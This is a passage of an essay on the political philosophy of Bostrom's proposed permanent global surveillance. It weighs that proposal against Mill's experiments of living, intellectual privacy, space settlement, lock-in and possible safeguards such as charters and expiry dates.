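Mill also defended "experiments of living". In a later chapter of the same book, *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, he argued that people should be free to try different ways of life as long as they did not injure others, and that practice should show what each was worth.

Permanent surveillance would rule out some of these experiments even if hardly anyone objected to them. Bostrom restricts the system to preventing widely condemned acts, such as destroying a city. But for the system to work, the authorities must also forbid harmless acts that far fewer people condemn, such as taking off a camera to pray, make love or sit alone in a wood. Hermits, some religious communities and amateur biologists would all have to live differently.

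Supporters of permanent surveillance can appeal to Mill's own exception for injury. An unwatched person might be building a weapon, and if one weapon could kill billions, even a tiny chance of that is a serious risk to impose on others. This argument is persuasive, but it stretches the idea of injury a long way, since almost none of the people surveillance restricts would ever have hurt anyone.

The authorities might let a few people live unwatched. If one person in a million would use a weapon, and the world would again tolerate only 0.01 expected successes, a lottery could exempt 10,000 of 8 billion people, assuming everyone else was monitored perfectly. But the exemption is for people who want to live unwatched, and attackers would want that more than most. If 1 per cent of humanity volunteered, including all 8,000 attackers, one volunteer in 10,000 would be an attacker, and the lottery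 could exempt only 100 people.

A better solution would be to search everything that enters or leaves a community and stop watching the people inside. This could work if the weapon needed something those people could not make themselves, but it would fail against weapons made of glass and batteries.

People may also need privacy to form opinions, even where every opinion is legal. In *The Dangers of Surveillance*, Richards (2013) defends "intellectual privacy", or protection from observation while people think, read and talk with those they trust. He makes the moral claim that free citizens should make up their own minds and the empirical claim that observation pushes people towards the mainstream. There is better evidence that observation affects what people say and read than that it affects what they believe.

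Richards quotes a contrary view from the judge Richard Posner, who held that a computer cannot invade privacy because it is not sentient. Posner added that automatic sifting keeps most private data from ever reaching an intelligence officer. People could still fear the software because it determines whose recordings an officer will see, though Posner may be right that nobody need feel embarrassed in front of it.

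### Nowhere else to go

People who rejected their society's values have sometimes moved away and founded a new society. The regime Bostrom describes would prevent this on Earth, since no country would be allowed to opt out, and it might have to prevent it in space as well.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, discuss a temporary international ban on sending probes to settle other star systems. Their paper is about a possible period of very fast AI-driven progress, when such journeys might become feasible. They think a star system would probably be easier to defend than to attack, so the first settlers to arrive might keep it indefinitely. A ban would give humanity time to decide how to govern the stars before anyone claimed them.

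Permanent surveillance would be another reason for the ban. Light takes more than four years to travel between Earth and the nearest star beyond the Sun. Officers on Earth would see a plot there four years late, and their orders would take another four years to arrive. They would have to trust the settlers to police themselves.

But a settlement without cameras would be valuable for reflection, because it would show how people think and live when nobody watches them. It would also give dissenters somewhere to go.

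If the ban were brief, humanity would lose little, because nearly all the stars will still be within reach in a thousand years. But if the vulnerability were permanent, there would be no obvious date for lifting the ban. Distance gives Earth some protection, since a virus could arrive only on a spacecraft, so Earth could let settlers leave and refuse to let them return. That would not stop a weapon that could cross space by itself, or help the billions who could never make the journey.

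### An experiment that nobody can safely run

By Mill's standard, people should judge the surveillance itself by comparing life with and without it. They could not safely make that comparison, because ending the surveillance might be fatal, and a long peace under it would not show that the danger had passed.

This would hamper moral thought as well as security policy. Felix Stocker, whose criticism Hanson quotes, doubts that people could solve moral philosophy "in a vacuum". *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar worry, that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. The worry applies less to Bostrom's system, which would allow more progress than a strict long reflection, but it still applies to any question that people could answer only by living unobserved.

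Hanson expects people living through a long reflection to get used to a static world and come to see it as proper, or even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group that liked it could keep it going for ever. His argument could extend to a surveillance system, since people could grow attached to that in the same way.

Habit would also make their conclusions hard to interpret. If people decided after a century of surveillance that privacy did not matter, nobody could tell whether they had discovered a truth or merely adapted. The conclusion that privacy did matter would be more credible, because they would have reached it despite what they were used to.

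People living under permanent surveillance could still learn a good deal about alternatives. One city could delete recordings after an hour instead of a year, or stop recording speech, and researchers could compare it with other cities. Historians could study how people lived before the surveillance began. Such work would show how people respond to somewhat less monitoring, and it might settle many practical disputes, but it would be a poor guide to how people born under surveillance would think without any monitoring.

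### Watchers with a stake in the answer

Richards argues that surveillance gives watchers power over the people they watch, through blackmail, discrimination and selective prosecution. For example, officials could punish a critic for an offence unrelated to the reason for the monitoring. Someone campaigning against the surveillance would be an obvious target, and few people could go without breaking a rule while being constantly recorded.

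Even honest watchers would have a stake in the outcome, because their jobs and status would depend on the system. Those who intercepted real plots would sincerely believe the system was necessary, and the watchers would hold most of the secret evidence that everyone else would need to judge whether it is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recognize that surveillance could help catch bioterrorists or a group planning a coup, but could also help a government find dissenters and entrench its rule. They expect AI to remove a restraint on dictators, who have always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey them. A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. If the regime governed the whole world, no rival state could displace it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

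Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the boldest version of this claim in *AGI and lock-in* (2022). They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and build institutions that pursued those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. This does not imply that anyone will do so. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

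A regime that lasted 300 years could shape what a dozen generations thought was normal, so the worry about reflection does not depend on a forecast about the next million years, which nobody can test.

The best answer to this worry is to separate the people who run the cameras from those who decide whether the cameras are still necessary, and to have an independent body watch both groups. Monitoring could then protect free debate by exposing officials who planned to suppress it. This separation would reduce corruption and self-interest, but the independent body would still depend on the operators for much of its information, just as intelligence oversight bodies now depend on the agencies they oversee.

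### If people decide that privacy matters

To see how these limits would work together, suppose that the surveillance regime has run for a century and keeps the annual risk of devastation at 0.01 per cent. After long public debate, 80 per cent of people conclude that privacy matters in itself, and that constant observation wrongs a person even if nobody misuses the recordings and nobody feels inhibited. Their view goes further than that of Richards, who values privacy largely because it helps people to think freely and protects them from abuse.

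People living under a permanent security regime could change how it treats them by having recordings deleted within hours, keeping human officers out of all but the most urgent cases and forbidding any use of the data in ordinary criminal trials. These limits would satisfy anyone who agreed with Posner that only a sentient observer can invade privacy, but not people who also objected to observation by software.

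They could also accept more danger. Suppose that giving everyone two unwatched hours a day would raise the annual risk of devastation from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. The risk over the next century would then rise from about 1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. If 6.4 billion of the world's 8 billion people thought a decent life was worth that risk, the other 1.6 billion would face it for something they did not value, and children not yet born would face it too. If the 1.6 billion had their way, the 6.4 billion would have to go on living in a way they considered wrong.

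People who disagree this deeply about values can often live under different laws, but not if one unwatched country could endanger all the others. A nation that acted on the majority's conclusion would be a "delinquent member", just as it would have been a century earlier.

Bostrom's standard could mean that the authorities should stop punishing people who remove their cameras, because most of humanity would no longer condemn removing them. It could also mean that the case for punishment has not changed, because nearly everyone still condemns mass murder, which the cameras exist to prevent. Bostrom does not say which reading is right, and it is not clear who would decide.

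His proposal that the system should need permission from several independent parties to run does not settle the matter either. If all of them had to agree, any one of them persuaded by the case for privacy could shut it down. If a majority were enough, whoever appointed them would control the decision. A world referendum would have a similar problem. A simple majority would let the 80 per cent end the surveillance, while requiring nine-tenths would let the other 20 per cent keep it for ever.

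The majority would thus be free to reach and publish their conclusion, but they might never be able to act on it. They would still have far more freedom than a totalitarian state allows. But Ord wants humanity to reflect so that it can choose its future, and on this subject it could choose only if someone found a defence that worked without monitoring.

### Charters, expiry dates and protected inquiry

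Governments could try to keep the system open to revision by writing limits into a charter before they build it. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that early agreement is easier because, before anyone knows who will win a race for power, each side may prefer a guaranteed fifth of the benefits to a 20 per cent chance of taking everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. Similarly, governments are more likely to accept strict limits on whoever runs the surveillance while none of them knows who that will be.

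Early rules can last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major agreement on outer space went nearly 60 years effectively unchanged. Such durability is encouraging if the rules are good, but it can also preserve mistakes. They also describe AI systems that could enforce a treaty even after every party regretted it. Nobody should use such a system to enforce the surveillance charter. A sensible compromise would make surveillance powers harder to expand than to reduce.

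Expiry dates, like those on Section 702, would be safer if they applied to separate powers instead of the whole system. Recording speech, storing data for more than a day and sharing it with ordinary police could each have their own expiry date. If legislators failed to renew one of these powers, surveillance would narrow, but the core system would keep running.

Regular votes on the core itself would be more dangerous. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly voting to end it, the chance of at least one such mistake over 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, would be about one in three. The charter's designers would have to decide how much of that risk to accept so that their descendants could overrule them.

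Richards' work suggests a third remedy, protected zones where people could read, think and confide in one another without surveillance. The legal scholars Citron and Gray (2013), in *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, share his concern but consider intellectual privacy "too narrow and politically fraught" to guide policy. They would instead limit technologies capable of broad and indiscriminate surveillance. Richards also holds that total surveillance is illegitimate. Both positions rule out Bostrom's system, but these writers were writing about ordinary crime and terrorism, not a weapon that could end civilization.

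Protected zones would be difficult to combine with universal surveillance, because plotters also need to read and confide in one another. The authorities could instead monitor only what people do with their hands and with dangerous objects, and leave their voices, books and screens alone. They would then discover plots later, when somebody began to assemble the weapon, which would be acceptable if assembly took weeks but not if it took two minutes. For many weapons, the authorities could therefore allow private conversations while still monitoring workshops.

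None of these remedies would end the need for surveillance. A charter could require governments to spend a fixed share of the surveillance budget on finding defences that would make it unnecessary, such as better vaccines or cleaner air. At Bostrom's figure of $140 per person, a tenth of the budget for 8 billion people would be about $112 billion a year. The people who run the surveillance should not control that money, because successful research would eliminate their jobs.
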